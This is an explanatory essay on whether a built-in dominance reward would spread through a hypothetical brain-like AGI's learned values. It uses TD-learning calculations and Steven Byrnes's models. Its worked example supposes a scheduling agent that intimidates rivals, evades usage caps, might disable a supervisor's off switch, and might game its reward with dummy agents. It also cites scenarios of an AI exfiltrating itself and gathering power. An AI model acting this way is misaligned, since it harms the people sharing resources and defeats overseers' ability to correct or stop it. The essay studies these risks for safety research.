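# Would a built-in reward for dominance spread through the learned values of a brain-like AGI?

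## The question and the parts of a brain-like AGI

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that would learn and decide by the same main principles as the human brain. It could invent technologies, run a company or carry out any other long project that people can. Researchers who study the idea expect such a machine to have a fixed reward function, the counterpart of innate drives like hunger and pain, which trains the rest of the system and so shapes everything it comes to want. Programmers would write that function and could put almost anything in it. They might, deliberately or not, include a reward for prevailing over others. It is an open question whether an agent with such a reward would want to win only the kind of contest it had already won, or whether repeated victories would make ever wider classes of dominating behaviour attractive to it.

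Suppose an agent schedules jobs on a computing cluster shared by several research groups, and its reward function rewards it whenever a competing agent withdraws a claim. Over a few weeks, it gets into six disputes over machine time. Each time, it threatens to flood the queue with its own jobs and the other agent backs down. Then a cloud supplier's agent opens a negotiation over the price of extra capacity, the cluster's managers bar any group from holding more than 40% of the machines, and a human supervisor asks the agent to release a block of machines it is using. Which of these will the agent now treat as something to win?

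The negotiation is most like the old disputes because it has an opponent who can give way. A rule cannot retreat or look frightened. The supervisor can give way, but she also has the authority to switch the agent off. How far the appeal of winning carries over from the disputes to these cases depends on how the agent's parts fit together.

### Reward and value

An agent of this kind learns by reinforcement. It tries things, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what was rewarded. In the introduction to his *Valence series* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher who writes about brain-like AGI, argues that the brain runs a "model-based", "actor-critic" version of this. In everyday terms, a person has a world model, so she expects a dropped ball to bounce and revises that expectation if it doesn't. She also uses the model to make choices, so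 if she wants a bouncy ball, she buys a different one. And if she drops the ball on her foot and it hurts, she probably won't do it again.

The actor proposes actions and plans. The critic, or value function, is a learning algorithm that uses past rewards to estimate whether a plan is a good idea. In the scheduling agent, the world model predicts that a rival will withdraw if threatened, the actor proposes the threat, and the critic estimates its value. If the estimate is high enough, the agent makes the threat. The reward function operates only afterwards, when the rival has or hasn't withdrawn.

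The critic then learns from its prediction error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value the critic had predicted. In the first dispute, the critic predicts almost no reward from a threat. When the rival withdraws and reward arrives, the error is large and positive, so the critic raises its estimate for threats. By the sixth dispute, the critic already predicts the win, so winning changes the estimate little. By then, the critic has also raised its estimates for whatever reliably comes before a win, and it may start to predict reward from a rival's name in the queue alone.

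So the reward function stays as the programmer wrote it, and the agent learns value from the rewards it experiences. *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, counts the computation of reward as part of the agent's environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. Unlike reward, value also depends on what the agent expects to happen later. In Byrnes's example, a hungry person can find the idea of walking to get candy attractive although the walk itself isn't pleasant.

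The reward function and the value function can conflict. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. Their reward function would score the drug as good, but their value function scores the plan of taking it as bad, and they act on the value function. An opioid addict who takes naltrexone goes further, in effect editing the reward function to match the value function.

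This means the critic alone determines how the scheduling agent first responds to the 40% rule or to the supervisor, because no reward has yet arrived for defying either. Training brings the critic closer to the reward function in familiar situations, but the two may diverge in unfamiliar ones. The reward function corrects the critic afterwards, but Byrnes notes that this is too late for some plans, such as an AI smuggling out a copy of itself. It would also be too late if the agent disabled a supervisor's off switch. *Human preferences as RL critic values*, a post by another writer on brain-like AGI, puts even more weight on the critic and suggests that it may be what primarily governs human behaviour, and so a brain-like AGI's as well.

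Byrnes thinks that in the brain, the signal that keeps or discards a thought is a mixture of value and reward, so the sharp distinction between the two is a simplification that fits AI textbooks better than neuroscience.

### The Steering Subsystem and the Learning Subsystem

Byrnes assigns these parts to regions of the brain in *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, last revised in January 2026. His Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless at first and becomes useful only through learning. His Steering Subsystem consists of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits come largely from the genome, and one of its jobs is to issue reward. In an example Byrnes calls oversimplified, the human brainstem rewards high social status and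 the squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so two broadly similar learning algorithms produce very different habits.

The Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts, which makes a dominance reward harder to build than it sounds. Mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that makes them run from an expanding dark blob overhead. The genome could not have tied that reaction to a pattern in the visual cortex, because each cortex learns its own patterns and the neurons that will represent a bird aren't fixed in advance. "Rival", "concession", "rule" and "supervisor" are learned concepts too. An innate dominance reward therefore has to respond to a cruder signal, perhaps a cowering posture for an animal or a withdrawal message in a log for the scheduling agent.

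Byrnes proposes that the brain gets from crude cues to rich concepts through a set of learned predictors, perhaps hundreds or thousands, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one signal of the Steering Subsystem from whatever thoughts are active. An essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels shame after a blunder in front of a scientist he admires, although no hardwired circuit contains the concept "scientist".

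Engineers would have more freedom than the genome in choosing rewards. Byrnes writes in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026) that a brain-like AGI would have a "reward function slot" in its source code. He expects developers to fill it with whatever general intelligence requires, probably including curiosity, and with drives they invent, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He does not expect them to copy human social instincts by default, since nobody yet knows how the brain implements those and an AGI could do without them. Developers might still copy a dominance reward if someone works out the human version, but it seems at least as likely that they would invent one. An obvious way to get a tough negotiator is to reward the AGI when the other side gives way, and a developer could do this without thinking about dominance.

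No brain-like AGI exists, and Byrnes says its algorithm has yet to be invented. He guesses that a superintelligent version will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but allows that it could take more or less time. Asterisk adds that many AI researchers think sufficiently large language models will not need a brain-like design, in which case Byrnes's model of the brain would have little bearing on AI safety.

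The neuroscience is also disputed. In a roundup that he calls caricatured, Byrnes counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins among the likely supporters of a cortex that learns from scratch. He lists as opponents most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution built specialised modules into the mind, and those who think that evolution "pretrained" the cortex. The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details". The essay's best anatomical evidence comes from Fei Chen and colleagues, who reported in 2023 that the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem of mice contain a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types. One would expect this if evolution stored its specific instructions there, but the variety of cell types is little evidence of what any of them reward.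 In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes writes that his hypotheses about social instincts need experimental data to ground the "armchair hypothesizing".

Some philosophers doubt that reward is innate. In symposium slides, de Font Reaulx describes two problems with the view that it is. That view treats science and love as mere means of triggering primary reinforcers, and it implies that the best life would consist of pressing a button. The slides also describe a rival view, on which reward is the satisfaction of goals that a person has acquired. If a brain-like AGI worked that way, an agent that had come to want victory for its own sake would find victory rewarding because it wanted it. The distinction between reward and value, which the case of the scheduling agent depends on, would then break down. But the objection applies more strongly to theories of the brain than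 to the engineering case, because a reward function that a programmer writes and then leaves alone is fixed.

### Dominance and prestige

Social scientists use "dominance" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, define it as the aspect of social hierarchy that arises from hostile encounters involving aggression, threats or intimidation. They separate it from prestige, which is status that comes from competence or the ability to benefit others. The distinction goes back to Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, who contrasted force or the threat of force with deference that people confer freely. They explain prestige through learning. People who copied the most successful individuals did well, and copying someone closely requires being near them, so learners came to ingratiate themselves with their chosen models.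 In return, according to Cheng in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling*, prestigious people may pass on valued knowledge, motivate the group to cooperate and contribute to collective projects. Researchers still use both concepts, and Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*, apply them to social networks in rural Colombia.

The scheduling agent won its disputes by threatening other agents. It could instead have won through prestige, with the others stepping aside because its schedules were better for everyone. A reward function that responds only to a withdrawal message gives the same reward in both cases, so whether the agent learns to be useful or menacing depends on which works first and takes less effort. A dominance reward in the strict sense would respond to signs of prevailing over another agent, such as the other's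 retreat, submission or fear. Retreat is the most ambiguous of these signs and probably the easiest to program.

Liking to win can also be confused with liking the prize. In each dispute the agent gained machine time along with its dominance reward. If machine time helps it earn other rewards, the agent would come to value threats as a way to get machine time, and would keep making them even without a built-in reward for dominance. An experiment in which winners go on to fight more therefore doesn't show that winning itself attracts them.

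### Spread, compounding and the absence of a limit

Going from "the agent has learned to like winning" to "the agent will try to dominate everyone" requires several claims, including that value spreads from the contests the agent won to similar situations, that this spread causes further spread, and, most boldly, that it never stops. None of the works named so far predicts this whole sequence outright. It combines separate claims, and each needs its own test.

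Some spread is unavoidable, since a critic that could value only exact repeats of the past would be useless. Byrnes describes a similar case, in which an AGI in training breaks rules without getting caught, at first in small and deniable ways, and benefits from it. On his account, the AGI learns over time that undetected rule-breaking is "just generally a good thing", because that behaviour has led to reward.

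Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain whether the spread lasts. A hardwired circuit can detect a large spider in view and issue negative reward, but it cannot detect a nearby spider that is out of sight. If only the critic generalizes, the aversion carries over to the hidden spider for a while and then fades, because the hidden spider never triggers negative reward. A person could close her eyes and feel better. Byrnes calls this generalization "downstream" of the reward. Generalization is "upstream" if a learned predictor feeds into the reward function itself. The resemblance between the two situations then produces real reward signals, and the aversion stays.

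Suppose the scheduling agent finds a way around the 40% rule. Nobody has withdrawn a claim, so with purely downstream generalization the agent gets no dominance reward, and the appeal of beating rules should fade unless the extra machines bring some other reward. With upstream generalization, beating the rule might itself trigger the dominance reward, and the appeal would persist.

The direct test for spread is to present a winner with something new and record what it does before it gets any further reward. Experimenters can run this test on animals, people and artificial agents. Learning theory predicts how far learned values should spread to new things, based on how similar they are to familiar ones. A winner's boldness towards a new rival of its own kind is weak evidence of how it would treat rules or supervisors.

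Compounding requires each gain in value to make the next one larger or more likely. Prediction error alone has the opposite effect, as the sixth dispute showed, so the compounding has to come from something else, most likely behaviour. An agent that values threats makes more of them, enters more contests and, if it keeps winning, collects reward from a wider range of opponents. Winning might also make it a better fighter. Biologists speak of a winner effect when earlier wins raise an individual's chance of winning or its readiness to fight. To provide evidence for compounding, a study would have to follow individuals through a series of wins and find that later wins add more than earlier ones, or that they lead to further wins. Comparing individuals before and after a single win cannot show this. Evolutionary simulations address the prior question of whether natural selection would favour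 a built-in reward for aggression, and how strong it would make that reward. They apply only loosely to AGI, since a programmer can install a reward that selection would have eliminated.

No finite experiment can show that the process has no limit, but a clear ceiling in one kind of agent would count against the claim for that kind. Theory can show when value stays bounded, and long-run studies of winners can show whether their appetite levels off. Defeats, other downsides or a competing reward might impose a ceiling. Byrnes illustrates the effect of a competing reward with a thought experiment in which an omnipotent being offers him a series of worsening bargains in exchange for harm to aliens he will never meet. On the first day, a speck of dust in one alien's eye prevents 100,000 HIV infections. By the tenth, he is offered a bubble tea for his spouse in exchange for a planet of billions.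 He refuses, even though no one would ever know, because the thought of the aliens' suffering triggers a negative reward. His rule-breaking AGI has no such reward, and he expects it to progress from small infractions to copying itself across the internet and gathering power. These imagined cases don't settle how real agents would behave, but they suggest that the number of disputes the scheduling agent has won may matter less than whether its reward function contains anything that would make defeating the supervisor unpleasant.

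## What learning theory predicts after repeated wins

For a simple enough critic, one can calculate how much each further win changes the scheduling agent's values and how far the change reaches. The simplest critic that generalizes is a linear one. It describes a situation s by a list of numbers φ(s), called features, which might record whether there is an opponent, whether the opponent can withdraw and how much machine time is at stake. The critic also keeps a list of weights w, one per feature. To estimate the value of a situation, it multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

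V(s) = w · φ(s)

After each step, the critic computes its prediction error δ and adjusts the weights. This is the temporal-difference update, or TD update:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

w ← w + αδφ(s)

Here r is the innate reward and s′ is the next situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α determines how much of the error the critic corrects in each update.

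Value spreads because of the φ(s) at the end of the update. The critic changes the weights of whichever features were present, so the value of every other situation with those features changes too. If all feature lists have unit length, a win that raises the value of one situation by 0.1 raises the value of another by 0.1 times the overlap of their features. The overlap is 1 for situations with identical features and 0 for situations with no features in common.

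Brains and large neural networks are not linear, but according to Sutton and Barto, almost all the useful convergence proofs in the field cover linear critics or simpler ones. Theory is therefore most informative about those critics.

### Repeating the same win

Suppose a dispute always ends in a win worth a reward of 1, with nothing afterwards. The learning rate is 0.1 and the critic starts with a value of 0. The first win produces an error of 1 and raises the value to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.9 and raises it to 0.19. After n wins the value is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.65 after 10 wins and 0.995 after 50. The tenth win adds less than 0.04 and the fiftieth about 0.0006. The value levels off at 1 because that is the reward, and a higher learning rate only gets it there sooner. At a rate of 0.5, it reaches 0.98 after six wins.

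If the innate reward is fixed, winning should be no more attractive after the thousandth win over the same opponent than after the hundredth. If the agent wins 80% of its disputes and gets nothing for the rest, the learned value of a dispute settles around 0.8 times the reward for a win. If the reward fades with repetition, that value would fall further.

The ceiling on learned value is higher if one win leads to more wins. In the textbook formula, value is the discounted sum of all future rewards. Suppose each win gives a reward of 1 and an agent expects to win a contest at every step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of its position is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 100. An agent's values could therefore keep rising long after it has learned what a single win is worth, if it finds ways to have contests more often. The sum is still finite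 as long as the reward is bounded and the discount factor is below 1.

Byrnes thinks the brain's critic mostly predicts the next burst of innate reward rather than the sum of all later ones. He notes that a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds doesn't seem twice as bad as one that hurts for 20, and that five minutes later he wouldn't remember which was which. On this account, the critic assigns a lifetime of victories about the same value as the next victory, and the ceiling stays near 1. Byrnes doesn't claim that the brain follows either formula exactly. The toe example is weak evidence about ambition, and the programmers of an AGI could use whichever formula works better.

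### From the win to the means of winning

Whatever comes before a win also gains value. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* explains that an agent that linked reward directly to action would learn only the last step of the chain that led to the reward. Richard Sutton devised TD learning in the 1980s partly to solve this problem.

Suppose the scheduling agent finds out a rival's deadline, prepares a batch of jobs, then threatens to flood the queue with them, and the rival withdraws. The threat reaches a value of 1 because the reward follows at once. Preparing the jobs earns no reward itself, but it leads to a situation with a value of 1, so with a discount factor of 0.9 its value approaches 0.9. The value of finding out the deadline approaches 0.81. Ten steps before the threat, the value is about 0.35.

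In textbook TD learning, this value travels back only one step per attempt. Byrnes calculates that if each step took 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million vacations before she could plan one a month ahead. He thinks brains avoid this problem because some concepts stay active throughout a plan. "I'm getting lunch" is in a person's mind on the bus to the restaurant and again when she bites into the sandwich, so one lunch is enough to attach value to the whole outing. If the scheduling agent has a concept like "making this rival back down", a single win could make every stage of the campaign attractive.

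The means can then become attractive without any thought of the end. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter. After a while he was reaching for it with no idea why. The scheduling agent might likewise start keeping a reserve of jobs ready when it has no dispute to use them in. To its managers, this preparation for conflict would look like a growing taste for domination.

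But the reserve gets its value from the wins it leads to. If rivals stop responding to threats, threatening loses value, and then so does the reserve. Value spreads backward only to what has helped the agent win, and the spread weakens with distance from the win unless a concept, like lunch in Byrnes's example, connects the two.

### From one contest to others like it

Sideways spread, to contests the agent has never entered, is closer to what people fear from a dominance reward. To see how it works, put several situations in order of how much they resemble the original disputes:

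- Situation 1 is a dispute with a rival agent.
- Situation 2 is the negotiation with the cloud supplier's agent.
- Situation 3 is the supervisor's request to release machines.
- Situation 4 is the 40% rule.
- Situation 5 is a weekly maintenance shutdown that takes machines offline.

The situations that follow are less and less similar to these. Suppose neighbouring situations have a feature overlap of 0.6, those two places apart 0.6² = 0.36, and so on. The agent tries to prevail in any situation it values above 0.3. For simplicity, each contest lasts one step, the dominance reward is 1 when a win triggers it, and the agent keeps practising in every situation it has found worthwhile.

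| Situation | Wins in 1 only | 1 to 3 pay | 4 and 5 pay too | 4 and 5 pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0 |

Wins in situation 1 alone are enough to make the agent try situations 2 and 3. If it is rewarded there, their values rise to 1, and the values of 4 and 5 rise to 0.6 and 0.36. The agent now tries 4 and 5, which it would have left alone before. If those are rewarded too, it goes on to try 6 and 7. If they bring no reward, their values fall to 0 and so does the value of 6, although the agent has never tried it. So the spread continues only while the agent is rewarded in the new situations it tries.

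The reward function determines which wins are rewarded. A reward for the other side's withdrawal could apply in situations 2 and 3, because the supplier's agent and the supervisor can both give way. It would not apply when the agent gets around a rule or a maintenance shutdown, because nobody withdraws. If only the critic generalizes, the learned value spreads no further than situations where someone can give way. That limit is somewhat reassuring, but those situations include conflicts with the supervisor.

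No value in the table goes above 1, and the frontier advances by two places each time, so the spread is steady rather than compounding. But real situations differ in many ways at once, so they are more like points on a flat map than points on a line. When a region on a map grows outward at a steady pace, its border gets longer, and each round brings more new situations within reach than the last. The number of contests the agent finds attractive could then grow roughly with the square of the number of rounds, even though the agent wants each of them no more than it wanted the first. This is an inference from geometry, and it also depends on the new contests being rewarded.

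The overlap of 0.6 is invented, and the result is very sensitive to it. With an overlap of 0.2 between neighbours, the agent would never try even the negotiation. With an overlap of 0.9, wins over rival agents alone would carry it as far as situation 12. In animals, evolution can tune how broadly learning generalizes. In an AGI, that breadth would depend on the architecture and the features the system happens to learn.

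What the agent learns also depends on which feature of a win gets the credit. Byrnes's first approximation is that credit goes to whatever thought is active when the reward arrives, which can be the wrong one. He retells a story from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies on a date, thought she had found true love, and learned later that evening that she was coming down with the flu. When a rival withdraws, the scheduling agent's active thought might be "it gave in to a threat", "the machines are mine" or "my forecast of the queue was right". Credit for the first thought would spread to the agent's dealings with its supervisor, while credit for the third would spread to better forecasting, which is harmless.

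Some critics cannot lower the value of pushing the supervisor to give way without lowering other values too. Sutton and Barto describe features that divide a grid into rows and columns. Whatever a critic with only these features learns about one square also changes its estimates for the rest of that row and column, so it cannot learn that one square alone is different. A critic with only separate features for "pushing someone to give way" and "dealing with the supervisor" has the same problem. If pushing the supervisor turns out badly, it has to lower the value of pushing anyone, of dealing with the supervisor at all, or both. To lower only the value of pushing the supervisor, it needs another feature for that combination.

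An even cruder critic might group all opponents together and give them a single value, an average weighted toward the most common cases. If 95 out of 100 contests are wins over rivals with a reward of 1, and 5 are clashes with the supervisor with a reward of −1, the group's value settles at 0.9. The agent could lose every clash with the supervisor indefinitely and still assign a positive value to the next one. Spread to unrewarded situations therefore fades only if the critic can distinguish them from rewarded ones. Hanna, who teaches reinforcement learning at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes in lecture slides that larger neural networks over-generalize less. A capable AGI is therefore less likely to make this mistake, and it would probably also win more often.

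### Why losses matter

The value the agent assigns to a losing contest falls gradually with repeated failures. In the table, the agent values situation 4 at 0.6 after being rewarded in situations 1 to 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded attempt removes a tenth of the remaining value, so the value falls below the threshold of 0.3 after seven attempts. If each failure brings a reward of -1 instead of 0, two attempts are enough. (Both figures ignore wins elsewhere, which would raise the value between attempts.) Seven attempts may be tolerable when the agent is trying to get around a limit on machine use, but not when it is trying to disable an off switch.

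The agent is also more likely to correct an overestimate than an underestimate, because it enters contests it overrates and sees the results, but avoids contests it underrates and learns nothing about them. If it tries situation 4 first and gives up only when that situation's value has reached 0, the value of situation 5 falls to 0 as well. Situation 5 might have been rewarding, but the agent has no reason left to try it. An agent that loses early can therefore end up valuing fewer situations than its reward function would support.

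It seems to follow that an agent that rarely loses gets few corrections, though this is an inference from the worked example, not a published theorem. A mediocre negotiator with a dominance reward would soon meet opponents who refuse to give way, and would come to want only the contests it could win. A superhuman one might beat the supplier, the supervisor and everyone after them, and each win would make the next contest look promising too. The training that makes an AGI more capable would then also remove the losses that might have limited its taste for winning.

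A strong agent can also be corrected when it wins. It may get nothing for the victory, as with the 40% rule, or other rewards may make the victory unpleasant. An outside authority can also punish wins, although shutting the agent down teaches it nothing unless somebody restarts it and trains it on the episode.

### A case of literal compounding

The ceiling of 1 applies to situations in which the agent has trained. In new situations, a linear critic can predict more than 1. Suppose an opponent's apology and an opponent's withdrawal have each come with a reward of 1 on separate occasions. The critic adds the two weights and assigns a value of 2 to a contest likely to bring both, even if the reward function never gives more than 1 for a win. The first such contest produces a prediction error of −1, and the critic starts to correct its estimate.

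Under one condition, the correction never comes and the values grow without limit. Imagine two situations that share a single feature, which has the value 1 in the first situation and 2 in the second. The critic must then value them at w and 2w. The first situation always leads to the second with no reward, and the critic updates only on that step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1:

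δ = 0 + 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w

w ← w + 0.1 × 0.8w = 1.08w

The first situation looks undervalued because it leads to one worth twice as much, so the critic raises w by 8%. This also raises the value of the second situation, so the error is larger at the next visit and w grows by another 8%. It doubles after nine updates and exceeds 2,000 times its starting value within a hundred, although the agent has never received any reward. A lower learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it, and w keeps growing with any discount factor above 0.5. If w starts out slightly negative, it grows in the negative direction instead, so the same flaw could give an agent an unlimited aversion to contests.

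The engineers John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy built a counterexample on this pair of situations. Sutton and Barto use it to illustrate what they call the "deadly triad", three ingredients that together can make values diverge. The first is function approximation, which here means generalizing through shared features. The second is bootstrapping, in which the critic learns from its own estimate of the next situation instead of waiting for the final outcome. The third is off-policy training, in which the critic updates on a different mix of situations than the behaviour it is evaluating would produce. With only two of the three, learning can be stable.

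The two-state case leaves out what happens next, which might make it misleading, so Sutton and Barto also describe a complete seven-state system known as Baird's counterexample. It has no rewards, and the critic can represent the correct values, which are all zero. The learned values still go to infinity under off-policy training.

On-policy training, in which the critic learns from every step the agent takes, removes the problem. An agent that enters the second situation must also leave it. If the contest then ends with no reward, the critic compares 2w with 0, and the update multiplies w by 0.6. The earlier step multiplied w by 1.08, so a full pass multiplies it by about 0.65. A false prediction of reward therefore shrinks by about a third each time the agent relies on it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved that on-policy TD learning with a linear critic converges. At a discount factor of 0.9,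 the guarantee still allows the critic's mean squared error to be up to ten times the smallest achievable. It also assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same, but the scheduling agent enters new contests as its values change.

A brain-like AGI would probably train off-policy to some extent. It might replay memories, and if it replayed the build-up to its victories more often than their aftermath, it would move towards the two-state case. According to Hanna's slides, a general-purpose agent has to learn about several reward signals and several ways of behaving at once, and with a single stream of experience this means learning off-policy.

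In practice, the combination is often harmless. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning And The Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and Strub (2018) point out that several algorithms use all three ingredients successfully, and conclude that the theory has at least a partial gap. Hanna treats each ingredient as a matter of degree. Engineers can look several steps ahead before they rely on an estimate, hold the training target fixed for a while, or control which memories the system replays. If values did diverge, the agent's estimates would probably become useless for choosing between plans, and its developers would probably notice before the agent took control of anything. The fault could also inflate the value of tidying the queue as easily as the value of threatening people.

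### Predictions that train themselves

In Byrnes's model of the brain, a prediction can serve as its own training signal, which sounds as if it could make learned value run away. He calls this "defer-to-predictor" mode. His example is a person who feels cold downstairs and goes up to get a sweater. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, nothing good has happened yet. The Learning Subsystem predicts that the plan is good, and the Steering Subsystem, with no evidence either way, sends that prediction back as if it were true. Once the sweater is on, its warmth and softness trigger innate reward, and the Steering Subsystem switches to "override" mode and sends a signal based on that reward.

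If the person's thoughts and surroundings stay the same, this loop preserves value without increasing it. A prediction of 0.8 comes back as 0.8, so the error is zero and nothing changes. A prediction of 0.2 would be just as stable. If her thoughts change along the way, the later prediction becomes the training target for the earlier one, as in TD learning with no reward and no discount. Only overrides bring in new information, and over time the predictor learns to anticipate the next one. The loop can keep the scheduling agent motivated through a long campaign against a rival, but it cannot make the victory more valuable than past victories have been.

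The Steering Subsystem can also override a learned prediction when nothing happens to confirm it. Byrnes's example comes from David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy and wanted to work on the stage crew of a play. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder and wait. After about 15 minutes of terror, the fear suddenly vanished, and it didn't come back. In Byrnes's interpretation, the predictor kept triggering fear until a hardwired circuit overrode it because nothing was happening, and the override retrained the predictor. A desire for victory that was never satisfied might end the same way, but in an AGI this would happen only if a programmer had written an equivalent circuit.

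In theory, the loop could inflate value in one way. Suppose the two situations worth w and 2w are thoughts, so that the agent considers a dispute and then imagines winning it. Without discounting, the move from the first thought to the second raises w by 10%. Normally, w then falls. It ends up 12% below its starting value if the agent's attention returns to the first thought, or 34% below if an override indicates that there was no reward. But Byrnes also believes that the brain suspends learning at some interruptions. A phone alarm that goes off while someone is doing algebra is no evidence about whether taking square roots was a good idea, so the brain should skip that update. If such interruptions regularly came just after the agent had imagined winning, w would rise each time without the decrease that normally follows.

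This requires a strange pattern of interruptions, and it is a deduction from a toy model that Byrnes says he has run only in his head. In ordinary conditions, defer-to-predictor mode stores value without adding to it.

### Must reward keep coming?

In May 2025, Byrnes proposed a rule that would limit spread much more strictly. He argued that a person wants to do something only if innate reward has followed the action within a second or so in the past and continues to do so, or if she is doing it as a means to a goal she has consciously in mind at the time.

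Before adopting this rule, Byrnes thought that if a person admires Alice, and Alice skateboards, then skateboarding becomes attractive to that person by association. He still thinks this happens in the short term, but learning continues. When the person imagines herself skateboarding, no innate reward follows, so her brain refines its concepts until "Alice skateboarding" is attractive and "me skateboarding" is neutral.

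For the scheduling agent, Byrnes's proposal agrees with the last column of the table, where the values of situations 4 and 5 fall to 0 no matter how many rivals the agent has defeated. The word "continuing" is important because it implies that past victories cannot keep the agent valuing new kinds of contest. On this view, resemblance alone cannot produce compounding in the long run.

The calculations above suggest that the rule might fail in two cases. The first is when the agent doesn't meet the unrewarded situation often enough to learn from it, and an AGI might get only one opportunity to escape its developers' control. The second is when the brain can't refine its concepts enough to distinguish the rewarded cases from the unrewarded ones, as with the crude critic that assigns a single value to all opponents.

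The innate reward may be easier to trigger than the rule suggests. Byrnes gives the example of a person alone in bed who makes himself laugh by thinking of something funny. The laughter is pleasant, and on Byrnes's account that pleasure is real innate reward. If the scheduling agent's dominance reward responded to an imagined surrender in the same way, any plan that brought a surrender to mind would keep triggering the reward on its own, and the restriction would exclude very little.

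Conscious goals are the exception. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* traces all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, to the reward function "directly or indirectly", and an indirect link can involve many steps. The scheduling agent may not enjoy breaking rules but still break this one because it believes that extra machines will help it outlast its next rival. It will want to do so for as long as it has that goal and that belief.

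Byrnes derives the rule from his general view of how brains learn and assign credit, and he cites no experiment that tests it. In June 2026 he warned that very little of the post containing the rule was still worth reading because his account of social drives had changed, but he left the rule in place.

### What planning changes

The agent in the worked example had to move along the line step by step because it evaluated each situation by its resemblance to situations it knew. An agent with a world model can skip most of the line because its critic can evaluate endings that the agent has only imagined. The 40% rule cannot withdraw, but the agent can imagine threatening the cluster's managers until they repeal it. That imagined scene contains a withdrawal by people, so the critic can give it a high value even though the agent has never threatened a manager. The value now depends on how closely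 the imagined ending resembles past victories, and almost any obstacle involves someone who could be made to yield.

Planning can also correct the agent before it acts. Byrnes imagines a tasty jelly bean that he could eat now, but a monster would bite his arm off tomorrow if he did. He has never lost an arm that way, but he leaves the jelly bean alone because he thinks ahead and the plan seems bad. The scheduling agent could likewise predict that defying the supervisor will get it switched off, and give up the plan without trying it. This correction lowers the value of that one plan but not the value of making her back down, and the agent could avoid the penalty with a plan that disables the switch first. Planning can therefore prevent the small failures that might have weakened the appetite, leaving the agent to act on it later.

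The value of a plan also depends on how the agent thinks about it. Byrnes argues that brains evaluate thoughts, and that the same future can seem more or less appealing depending on which aspects of it a person attends to. The agent's world model could represent the supervisor's request as a competing claim on the machines, which would overlap heavily with the old disputes, or as an instruction from the person in charge, which might have almost no overlap with them. An agent that represents every request as a competing claim would see contests everywhere, even without further wins.

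In some cases planning would make the spread narrower. If learning has assigned the credit for past wins to the sight of a claim disappearing from the queue, the agent's easiest plan is to create dummy agents that file and withdraw claims all day. This would harm only the research groups waiting for the machines. Byrnes doesn't expect brain-like AGI in general to pursue reward itself, because its desires attach to learned concepts. An agent that had come to want real rivals to submit would have no use for the dummies, just as most people who want friends are not satisfied with paid ones.

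A planner may also learn from imagined contests, which brings back the deadly triad. Sutton and Barto note that the instability occurs just as strongly in planning methods, where the agent knows its environment completely, so an accurate world model does not prevent it by itself. The result depends on which imagined steps the critic learns from. If the agent often rehearses the moment a rival gives way but rarely the step after it, its updates resemble the ones that raised w by 8% each time. If it also imagines the aftermath, in which the rival has gone, the machines are running and no further reward arrives, the critic gets the downward updates as well.

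## What brain-like AGI researchers say about status and dominance drives

The scheduling agent likes to win because someone coded a dominance reward into it. Many people also like to win, and developers who copy parts of the human reward function might unintentionally copy whatever causes this. Byrnes doubts that evolution built a specific reward for status or dominance. He thinks people learn to seek status because of simpler innate rewards.

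### Why status is too abstract to be innate

Byrnes starts with two people who want different things, such as pizza and sushi. The one who gets more of what she wants is "leading" and the other is "following". Status is roughly a shared, unspoken understanding of how far a person can lead before others push back. In these terms, a person follows a dominant leader out of fear, and follows a prestigious leader because she has come to want what the leader wants.

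Everyone has a reason to lead, because leading helps people satisfy their other desires. A hungry leader can choose when to eat, and a curious one can choose the topic of conversation. People can learn this from experience, but Byrnes thinks experience only partly explains the desire to lead. He compares this desire to the avoidance of cliff edges, which is both learned and innate, whereas people avoid loaded guns because of what they have learned and large harmless spiders because of an innate reaction. He doesn't think the innate source of the desire to lead is a drive "to lead" or "to be dominant".

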